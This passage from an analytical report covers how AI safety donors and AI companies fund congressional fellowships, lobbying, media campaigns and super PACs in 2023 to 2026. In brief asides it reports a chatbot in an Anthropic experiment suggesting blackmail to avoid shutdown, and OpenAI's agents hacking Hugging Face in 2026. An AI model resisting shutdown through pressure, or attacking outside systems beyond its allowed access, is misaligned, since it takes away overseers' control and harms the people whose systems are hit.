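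Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the article for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the placements, which Horizon published, but few people outside the field would have known that one donor funded most of the salaries.

Politico also found a 2022 document about the new fellowship that invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views. Both may be true, since the document dates from the trial that Open Philanthropy incubated, and an organisation can attract like-minded applicants without rejecting others. Calls for applications have also appeared on online forums popular with effective altruists, which probably attracts like-minded applicants too. Advertising through universities should widen the pool.

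Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made the main ethics objection. He argued that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funders have an interest, and described the practice as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, also objected.

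Stretton's description of the funder is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy sold no AI, but it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Some fellows had come directly from large AI companies. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that former employees are sometimes among those companies' sharper critics. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what any particular fellow thinks.

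Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy had been a "really hands-off" funder from the beginning, and that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. The fellows' work at the time included auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa, which are not obvious priorities for someone worried about extinction. He also said Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. In a tax filing republished by Siviq, Horizon told the IRS that it applies conflict-of-interest policies when it selects fellows.

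Horizon's donor policy has the same limit as the think tanks' independence rules. It can stop a donor from paying for a fellow to promote a particular bill, but the donor can still fund experts in the fields that worry it most.

Stretton's standard would be hard to apply consistently, though. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, has long paid for health professionals to work in Congress for a year, and it has its own views on health policy. If a funder's interest in a subject disqualified its fellows, most fellows would have to work on something they knew little about. A stronger version of his objection is that a funder's fellows can have too much influence when few other people in Congress know the subject. A health fellow joins a Congress that hears from hundreds of health experts with different backers, whereas in 2023 an AI fellow might have been the only person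 in the office who understood AI.

### Horizon's donors and two older programmes

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles figures from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that in a single grant, the largest listed. About $17.7 million came through sponsors of donor-advised funds, such as National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. These charities hold money for individual donors and pass it on at their suggestion. The filings name the charity instead of the donor, so they don't show who originally gave almost 60% of the money.

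Horizon's dependence on Good Ventures is hard to measure. Good Ventures' recorded share of its funding is 39%, but Moskovitz and Tuna have made other gifts through a fund at the Silicon Valley foundation, so some of the $6.5 million Horizon received from that foundation may also be theirs. Other donors include the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which gave $75,000, and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy also names as a supporter. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a website for charities seeking grants.

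Horizon has also received far more than it spends. Grantable lists about $9.7 million in expenses over three years, so Horizon has probably built up a large reserve, which would make it less dependent on any donor's next gift.

TechCongress is the closest comparison to Horizon. Travis Moore, a former House aide, started it after struggling to find anyone who could answer his questions about technology, and he modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson fellowships. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), it has placed 140 people with both parties, including 16 in its 2026 class. Like Horizon, it is a nonprofit that pays fellows so that offices don't have to. It recruits people with technology experience, whatever policy they want to work on, and places them only in Congress. About two-thirds of its fellows move into public service or nonprofits afterwards, compared with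 over 90% by Horizon's count for its own fellows. But Horizon selects people who already want a career in policy, and the two programmes don't count the same kinds of job.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much larger and older programme, which began in 1973. Most of its fellows have doctorates. Federal agencies generally pay for fellows in the executive branch, while scientific societies sponsor many of those in Congress, often with the society's name in the fellow's title. An outsider can then see, for example, that an engineering society is paying for an aide who works on energy. Horizon pools its donations, so outsiders can't link a fellow to a particular donor. Pooling may also protect fellows, because they have no single donor to please.

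Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the AAAS programme. Stretton's phrase about the AI industry describes this arrangement much better than it describes Horizon. AI safety donors were therefore competing with companies to supply Congress with experts.

Impala's profile of Horizon's grantmaking, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS. Horizon may have made these grants because it wants Congress to have more technical staff, whoever recruits them. Still, because both have received a little of the same money, neither is a fully independent alternative to Horizon.

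### What a free aide changes

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. Lawmakers care about far more issues than their staff have time for. A lobbyist who brings research, draft text and political intelligence makes it easier for a sympathetic lawmaker to work on one of those issues. In their model, the lobbyist adds to the lawmaker's resources without changing the lawmaker's preferences.

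A simple example shows how this could work with a fellow. Suppose a senator's staff have 60 hours a week for technology and the senator wants to divide them equally between AI and rural broadband, so each gets 30. A fellow then arrives who can work 40 hours a week, but only on AI. If the senator still wants an equal split, each issue now gets

$$\frac{60 + 40}{2} = 50 \text{ hours}.$$

The fellow does 40 of the 50 hours of AI work. Permanent staff do the other 10 and spend the rest of their time on broadband. The donor has paid for 40 hours of AI work but increased the total by only 20, from 30 to 50. A senator with no interest in AI would have no reason to take such a fellow.

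If the theory holds for Horizon, its fellows will mostly join offices that already want to work on AI. Those offices will then produce more bills, letters and hearings on the subject, but few members will change their votes. The first prediction fits what Politico found, since three of the four senators it named were already planning AI legislation and the fourth had his own framework. But any office that needed an AI expert would want a free one whether or not the theory is true, so this is only weak support.

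A lobbyist decides which lawmakers to help, whereas Horizon's fellows and host offices choose each other. The donor chooses the subject but has little say over which side benefits. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken Horizon fellows. Some fellows have written essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Funding Horizon would probably be a wasteful way to buy support for one policy.

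The theory's weakest assumption here is that lawmakers know what they want. This is reasonable for taxes or abortion, because most members have held firm views on them for years, but much less so when a senator has only told an aide to do something on AI. Whoever writes the first list of options in that office, who may well be a fellow, has a real chance to influence what the senator ends up believing. Concerns about undue influence are therefore more serious there than in an office that already has a clear position.

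No public evidence shows that a Horizon fellow changed a particular provision of a bill. The most specific suggestion of such influence concerns Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's also drafted letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

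This is suggestive at most, because Banks had long been a prominent critic of China and national security conservatives had their own reasons to limit chip exports. The fellow may have done useful drafting for a senator who had already made up his mind, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

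The Examiner's article also shows how the criticism had changed since 2023. Stretton had worried that fellows would serve AI companies. The Examiner repeated his remark, but its main concern was that fellows might help effective altruists restrict chip sales, a policy opposed by Nvidia, the largest chipmaker. The two concerns are nearly opposite, since a fellow can't easily oppose Nvidia and serve the industry at once. But companies' interests differ, and Anthropic has supported export controls.

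Fellows in other programmes have described their work on legislation more openly. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that she worked on a broadband bill in 2020 and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander helped a Senate committee draft proposals for renewing a research grant programme for small businesses. These are the fellows' own accounts, and neither shows that the text would have been different without them, but they are evidence that fellows do more than answer technical questions. Houed also found that seniority and committee seats mattered more than good ideas, which limits what any aide can do.

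Horizon's clearest documented contribution was at the health department, where one of the first Horizon fellows helped run the programme of free Covid tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. It was ordinary administrative work, unrelated to AI.

Horizon fellows, like CSET's former analysts, probably have more influence if they stay in government. The Examiner describes one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government after their fellowships. Once a former fellow takes a permanent job there, the government pays the salary and Horizon's donors have no formal control over the work.

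## Lobbying groups founded since 2023

Think tank analysts and fellows can tell lawmakers a lot about AI, but they rarely ask them to vote a particular way. By 2023, many AI safety advocates wanted specific laws and needed organisations that could openly lobby for them.

Limits on lobbying by charities were a strong reason to start new groups. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, got around these limits by setting up a separate 501(c)(4), the Action Fund, which registered with Congress in September 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also began in 2023, registered in March 2024.

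The new groups also needed people who knew how a bill gets through Congress, whereas CSET had looked for experts on China, intelligence and AI. In a report on its lobbying, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) named two in-house lobbyists: Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. ARI also paid outside lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, and Lisa Kountoupes, who once managed the White House's relations with the House of Representatives.

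Lobbyists still do a lot of teaching. Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the Action Fund, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that educational meetings build trust because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called education "the primary thing that we do". So an aide who knew little about AI could get a friendly introduction from either side before being asked for a vote.

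### Six groups and their requests

| Group | Began | Leading figures | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000, policy focus from 2024 | Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky | An international halt to the development of superintelligence |
| Encode | 2020 | Sneha Revanur | Safety rules for large AI developers |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | Dan Hendrycks, who directs its sister charity | Safety testing and security for advanced AI |
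| ARI | 2023 | Eric Gastfriend, Brad Carson | Federal rules for AI companies, without a ban on state rules |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Andrea Miotti | A ban on superintelligence |
| Secure AI Project | By 2025 | Nick Beckstead | Published safety plans and incident reports |

Superintelligence here means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything.

ARI has the most conventional Washington operation of the six. Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who ran an addiction-treatment company with his father, had earlier co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. He told Matsakis in 2023 that he was funding ARI entirely himself. Open Philanthropy later made large grants for both ARI's lobbying and its charitable work. ARI's president, Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. The group works on much more than extinction risk. It has lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate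 images published without consent, and has campaigned against federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI rules.

Encode began as a youth group concerned with unfair algorithms, and catastrophic risk became a large part of its work only later. The Future of Life Institute has given it a fairly large grant and the Survival and Flourishing Fund a smaller one. In California, outside groups can co-sponsor a bill by helping to write and promote it. Encode and the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The next year Encode and the Secure AI Project, another 501(c)(4), co-sponsored a milder bill, SB 53, which became law and makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The groups don't have to disclose any of this state work in federal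 lobbying reports.

MIRI and ControlAI ask for much more. After two decades of technical research, MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It is still a 501(c)(3) charity, and its past donors include Open Philanthropy and Vitalik Buterin. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt. Such a book doesn't normally count as lobbying, so the limit on charity lobbying matters less to MIRI than to most groups. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has relied heavily on advertising and online video.

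Other groups tried similar work with different backers. Daniel Colson, also a former effective altruism organiser, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Within two months he had met two dozen lawmakers, and news outlets were reporting his polls. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money.

### How to read a lobbying disclosure

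An organisation with its own lobbyists files a quarterly report with Congress, and an outside lobbying firm files a separate one for each client. ARI's disclosures show what the public can learn from these reports and how much they leave out.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July to September 2024. Groups round this figure to the nearest $10,000, and it should cover staff time, overheads and payments to outside firms. ARI used "Method A", which follows the definition of lobbying in the lobbying law. Organisations may instead use a definition from the tax code, which can also include state lobbying and appeals to the public.

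The report then lists the subjects of the lobbying. Two of ARI's three entries mention only the responsible governance of AI and other emerging technologies, which could mean almost anything. The third is more useful because it names the annual spending bill that covers the Commerce Department. Finally, the report lists the lobbyists, their former government jobs and the institutions they contacted, which were both chambers of Congress but not the White House.

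ARI also hired an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, whose *Lobbying Registration* took effect in November 2025. The only specific issue it lists is "Regulation of artificial intelligence". The firm's two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, had both worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's technology legislation. Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. The registration suggests that ARI was relying on connections rather than technical expertise. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, inferred the opposite, having described the two lobbyists as having no congressional experience.

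Donors rarely appear on these forms, because a registrant must name another organisation only if that organisation both contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and takes part in or supervises the work.

Lists of bills in lobbying reports can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported $30,000 from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity. The firm listed more than twenty bills, most of them from the Congress that ended in January 2025. Those bills could no longer pass, so the firm probably copied them from earlier reports.

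Lobbyists don't have to state which side they took on a bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows four bills for one of OpenAI's lobbying contracts, and the American Security Fund, a safety group, lists each of them or its counterpart in the other chamber. The two may have wanted the same changes or opposite ones. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a reader has to check a company's public statements to find out.

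According to a claim circulated among AI safety advocates, several lobbyists from one firm worked for both OpenAI and the Action Fund in 2024. The same OpenAI record lists Tony Samp, a former adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, as a lobbyist for OpenAI. It doesn't show whether he also worked for the Action Fund, because the firm would have reported that work separately. The claim is plausible, since lobbying firms often have clients with competing interests, but confirming it would require a matching report with the Action Fund as the client. Even that report would show only that the two had hired the same people, not that they had coordinated their requests.

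### Lobbying budgets compared

Congress has no reporting category for AI safety groups, so any total depends on whom one counts. ARI gives a rough idea of the scale. Legis1 puts its lobbying at $2.81 million since April 2024. If that covers the seven quarters to December 2025, the average annual rate is

$$\frac{\$2.81 \text{ million}}{7} \times 4 \approx \$1.6 \text{ million}.$$

The true figure for 2025 could be between about $1 million and $2 million. ARI's modest spending in the third quarter of 2024 suggests that it spent more later. But Legis1 may have counted some money twice, because the $980,000 that ARI's three earlier outside firms received should already be in ARI's own reports.

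| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | — |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | about $3.6 million from April to September |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $5.6 million |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $3.75 million |
| ARI (estimate) | $1.6 million | — |

The 2025 figures for Meta and OpenAI come from Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, as summarised in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Nvidia's is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combine half-year totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter totals from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*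 (2026). Nvidia's amount for April to September is derived from Infobae's figures. Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

The four companies together reported about $37 million in 2025, and ARI spent roughly 4% of that amount. If all the other safety groups combined spent twice as much as ARI, which is only a guess, the safety groups' total would be just under $5 million. That is about an eighth of the companies' total, but more than either OpenAI or Anthropic reported alone. Applying the same guess to 2026 would be risky, because ARI had hired another firm and both AI developers were spending much more.

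Even the company totals are uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The amounts that Infobae took from the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they wouldn't change the sum of the same three figures. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports to the companies' own.

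Companies also lobby on many subjects besides safety rules. Anthropic's topics in 2026 included children's online safety, chip exports, military procurement and the electricity costs of data centres, while Nvidia's included quantum computing. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation. Companies therefore spent only part of the $37 million competing directly with the safety groups, and Anthropic sometimes wants the same things as those groups.

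Headcounts make the gap look even wider. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. But Public Citizen counted anyone who reported AI as a subject even once, and many outside lobbyists divide their time among a dozen clients. The numbers are better evidence of how closely companies can watch Congress, since six companies with 307 lobbyists are very unlikely to miss a bill that threatens them.

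POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he said, "All of the money is on the side of no regulation." The lobbying reports omit most of what both sides spend on research, advertising and elections. For example, ARI's political action committee, ARI PAC (2026), reports to the Federal Election Commission instead.

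### Appeals to the public

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how donors and advocacy groups now try to reach the public by paying people who already have an audience.

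ControlAI has reached far more viewers by paying other creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme, drew 1.8 million. These figures don't show whether the videos persuaded viewers. Hank Green, whose channel ran the sponsored episode, said he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill everyone.

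The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. That would come to $1.2 million a year, close to the estimate of ARI's annual lobbying spending. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, trained creators for eight weeks and required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counted as one of those effects, so fellows could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

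Competition for viewers also rewards alarming claims. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the new title probably gave viewers a distorted idea of the main finding.

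Some critics think the campaign is crowding out other concerns. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarised the field and undermined policy just when civil rights needed more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and himself a prominent advocate, thinks many people in the movement are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

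Humans First, which grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, was an attempt to reach Trump supporters. Its first public meetings, in early 2026, brought together people from the left and right. One in March, in a New York church hall, featured an organiser from a left-wing climate group and an associate of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. A month later Humans First relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. She said the left and right worked too differently for the original plan. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

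The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces the project's early funding to Open Philanthropy and reports that some Trump allies suspected "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy backers disguise as a popular movement. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that she had taken no money from him. The article names no current donor, so its readers can't check whether she had taken his money.

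AI safety money helped to create Humans First, but that doesn't show that Kremer or the signatories are insincere. Kremer talks mainly about chatbots that manipulate children, a concern she could easily have reached without effective altruists, and Bannon had a large audience of his own. Critics also cited a figure from the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, which put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years. That sum includes left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI.

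Other advocates saw the same opportunity among conservatives. Public First Action launched a $15 million conservative AI project, which is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in 2025 (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Volunteer groups have received much less money. Large donors may have been cautious partly because volunteers are harder to supervise than a team of lobbyists. PauseAI US, which organises supporters to press for a pause in advanced AI development, has been looking for donors, as have the Action Fund and the Secure AI Project. Some organisers want donors to back many groups with different politics, so that AI doesn't become as partisan as climate change.

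### Access after the summer of 2026

Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Then OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Soon afterwards Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and other members kept joining. He told Intelligencer, in a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, that about six came through "frantically asking a bunch of questions". They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do, and it seemed to him that they were asking for the first time.

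This is one advocate's account of one day, and Soares has a motive to believe his message is getting through. A Senate hearing on rogue AI at about the same time offers some support for his account. The witnesses included Kokotajlo, the president of METR and the head of Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One observer who watched the whole hearing reported that senators from both parties knew the details of the Hugging Face attack and wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. He was delighted and may have judged the senators generously, but the witness list alone shows that people from the AI safety movement had become the obvious experts to call.

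The timing suggests that these groups gained access because of events, not money. Safety groups had been lobbying for three years, and their spending doesn't seem to have risen enough that summer to explain such a sudden change. The pollster David Shor found that, after Coxon's resignation, AI's importance to voters rose as much in about a week as it had in the whole previous year. None of these groups' advertising campaigns had produced nearly as large a shift.

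Money better explains who was ready when lawmakers started asking questions. Donors had helped pay for METR's tests and had supported MIRI for two decades. Without them, Congress would still have held hearings about the attack, but it might have heard mostly from cybersecurity firms, which would probably have treated it as an ordinary security failure. The role of money is less clear in Representative Greg Casar's case. Mowshowitz writes that Soares and Yudkowsky's book had convinced Casar of the danger before the hack. Donors had supported the two writers' institute, but nobody had to lobby Casar for the book to persuade him.

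Events also drove company lobbying. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, which Axios describes as a turning point in the company's dealings with the administration. OpenAI was discussing cybersecurity tests and oversight with officials in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 23% that quarter, by POGO's count, so lawmakers who suddenly wanted to talk about AI were hearing more from both sides.

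The new access may not last. Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But even after the September surge, they ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

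## Election spending in 2025 and 2026

AI safety donors entered elections largely in response to spending by the AI industry. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with around $100 million to spend. Safety advocates feared that it would deter candidates from supporting AI regulation, and within months they had a rival network, Public First.

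### The crypto precedent

The fear came from the 2024 elections, when the cryptocurrency industry spent tens of millions of dollars through its super PAC, Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and helped allies and potential allies in both parties. It didn't have to win every race, because a politician who had watched a colleague lose could easily decide that opposing the industry wasn't worth the trouble.

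Some people in Silicon Valley expected the method to work again. Political consultants cited in *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, an October 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, say the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it successfully in 2024. The same events led Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, to start giving to candidates. He told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he didn't want AI companies to gain the influence that crypto had gained. He gives to politicians in both parties who seem open to taking AI risks seriously.

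Leading the Future copied Fairshake closely. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had advised Fairshake (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission), and it wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

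Most of the advertisements were not about AI. Leading the Future praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. Public First took the same approach, quoting a compliment from President Trump in its advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) cites both as examples of advertisements so generic that viewers were unlikely to guess who had paid for them.

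Leading the Future also had less money than its announcements suggested. In April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes that money as committed, and some of it never arrived. Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

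### How money reaches an advertisement

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. By the end of June 2026, the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First can support either.

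Public First Action, a nonprofit, can keep its donors anonymous. When it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the amount and Public First Action's name, so the public often can't find out whose money it was. In early April, the only such transfer in the public record was $50,000 to Defending Our Values. The super PAC must also report what it spends for or against each candidate, which lets the public follow the spending almost to the day. According to Transformer's tracker, which compiles these reports, Jobs and Democracy spent $167,116 on 6 April to support Alex Bores, a candidate in New York.

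Filings do name donors who give directly to one of the super PACs, although sometimes too late to matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) dates the filing that disclosed this to mid-July, about three weeks after the network's most expensive primary.

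### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February and another $20 million on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million. Reports published between those dates correctly give the total as $20 million.

It is harder to reconcile the claims about Anthropic's share. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. But the nonprofit had announced the $80 million three weeks before the second gift, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, or a quarter. If the second gift came on top of the $80 million, Anthropic's share was at most

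$$\frac{\$40 \text{ million}}{\$80 \text{ million} + \$20 \text{ million}} = 40\%.$$

Scripps probably combined an old total with a new figure for Anthropic.

Neither gift could lawfully have gone to the super PACs under Anthropic's terms. The money was for public education and policy work, and Public First Action could not use it to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. This restriction became public only in April, when Transformer published *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned it before, even though several prominent articles had misreported the gift. Bloomberg Government headlined its report on the February gift *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and Pigman called the recipient a super PAC.

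The restriction probably matters less than it seems. If Anthropic pays for polling, events and staff, other donors' money can go to elections. Anthropic's gifts may also have raised how much the nonprofit could spend on campaigns. Under the usual advice to keep election work below half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, $40 million of education and policy work would allow nearly $40 million of election work. This follows from the tax rules and isn't evidence that anyone planned it.

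### The argument over undisclosed donors

By April, Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because of the restriction, none of that money could have come from Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly named donor, so all of it must have come from people whom voters could not identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed this out and called it ironic, since Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Transformer is close to the movement it was criticising, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

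Leading the Future compared well on donor disclosure, since its super PACs named all their donors. It also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which almost certainly has other, anonymous donors, but that nonprofit wasn't passing money to super PACs at the time. Its openness had limits, though. The AI search company Perplexity, which can't spend on federal elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate company. The Brockmans gave personally, which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the midterms.

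Public First Action told Transformer that it doesn't comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, was then the largest individual donor to its super PACs, with a gift of $500,000 under his own name. He said using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He gave the money to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and Leading the Future in particular.

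Cohen is right about common practice, as Transformer accepts, but his answer doesn't address the charge of inconsistency. Transformer offers a better defence. Rules that make AI companies publish safety information are meant to help outsiders spot a dangerous product, while campaign finance rules are meant to prevent corruption, and someone can reasonably care more about the first. Still, voters have good reason to ask whether an anonymous donor is a worried academic or a large shareholder in an AI company, and they can't tell. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress Action said he would prefer that none of these super PACs existed, but as long as they do, he wants some of the money to support regulation.

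The untraceable sum may have grown a lot after April. Public First Action says it had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June.

### Gifts from company staff

Employees of AI companies have also given directly to candidates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Those who gave donated about $12,500 each on average, which implies roughly 70 donors. The median was $6,500, and a few large donors raised the average, including one who gave more than $146,000. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of their largest donors seemed to work on safety.

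These totals are based on the employers that donors list on FEC forms, and some of those listings are wrong. One person who gave $17,500 was still listed as an OpenAI employee after moving to Anthropic in 2024.

The sums are small next to a super PAC's budget, but a campaign can do more with them. It can hire staff, hold rallies and choose its own message, whereas a super PAC cannot consult the candidate and may run embarrassing advertisements. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before they get outside help.

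Anthropic staff concentrated their gifts on two legislators who wrote state AI laws. Bores, who wrote New York's, received $186,000, which would take at least 27 people giving the legal maximum of $7,000. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, received more than $110,000. Anthropic says that its employees give as private citizens, which is legally correct, and the filings contain no evidence that the company told them whom to support. People who work together and worry about the same risks can choose the same candidates without being told to.

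In April the company also set up AnthroPAC, a separate PAC for employee contributions. By late May it had collected $119,019 and had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

### Guardrails Alliance

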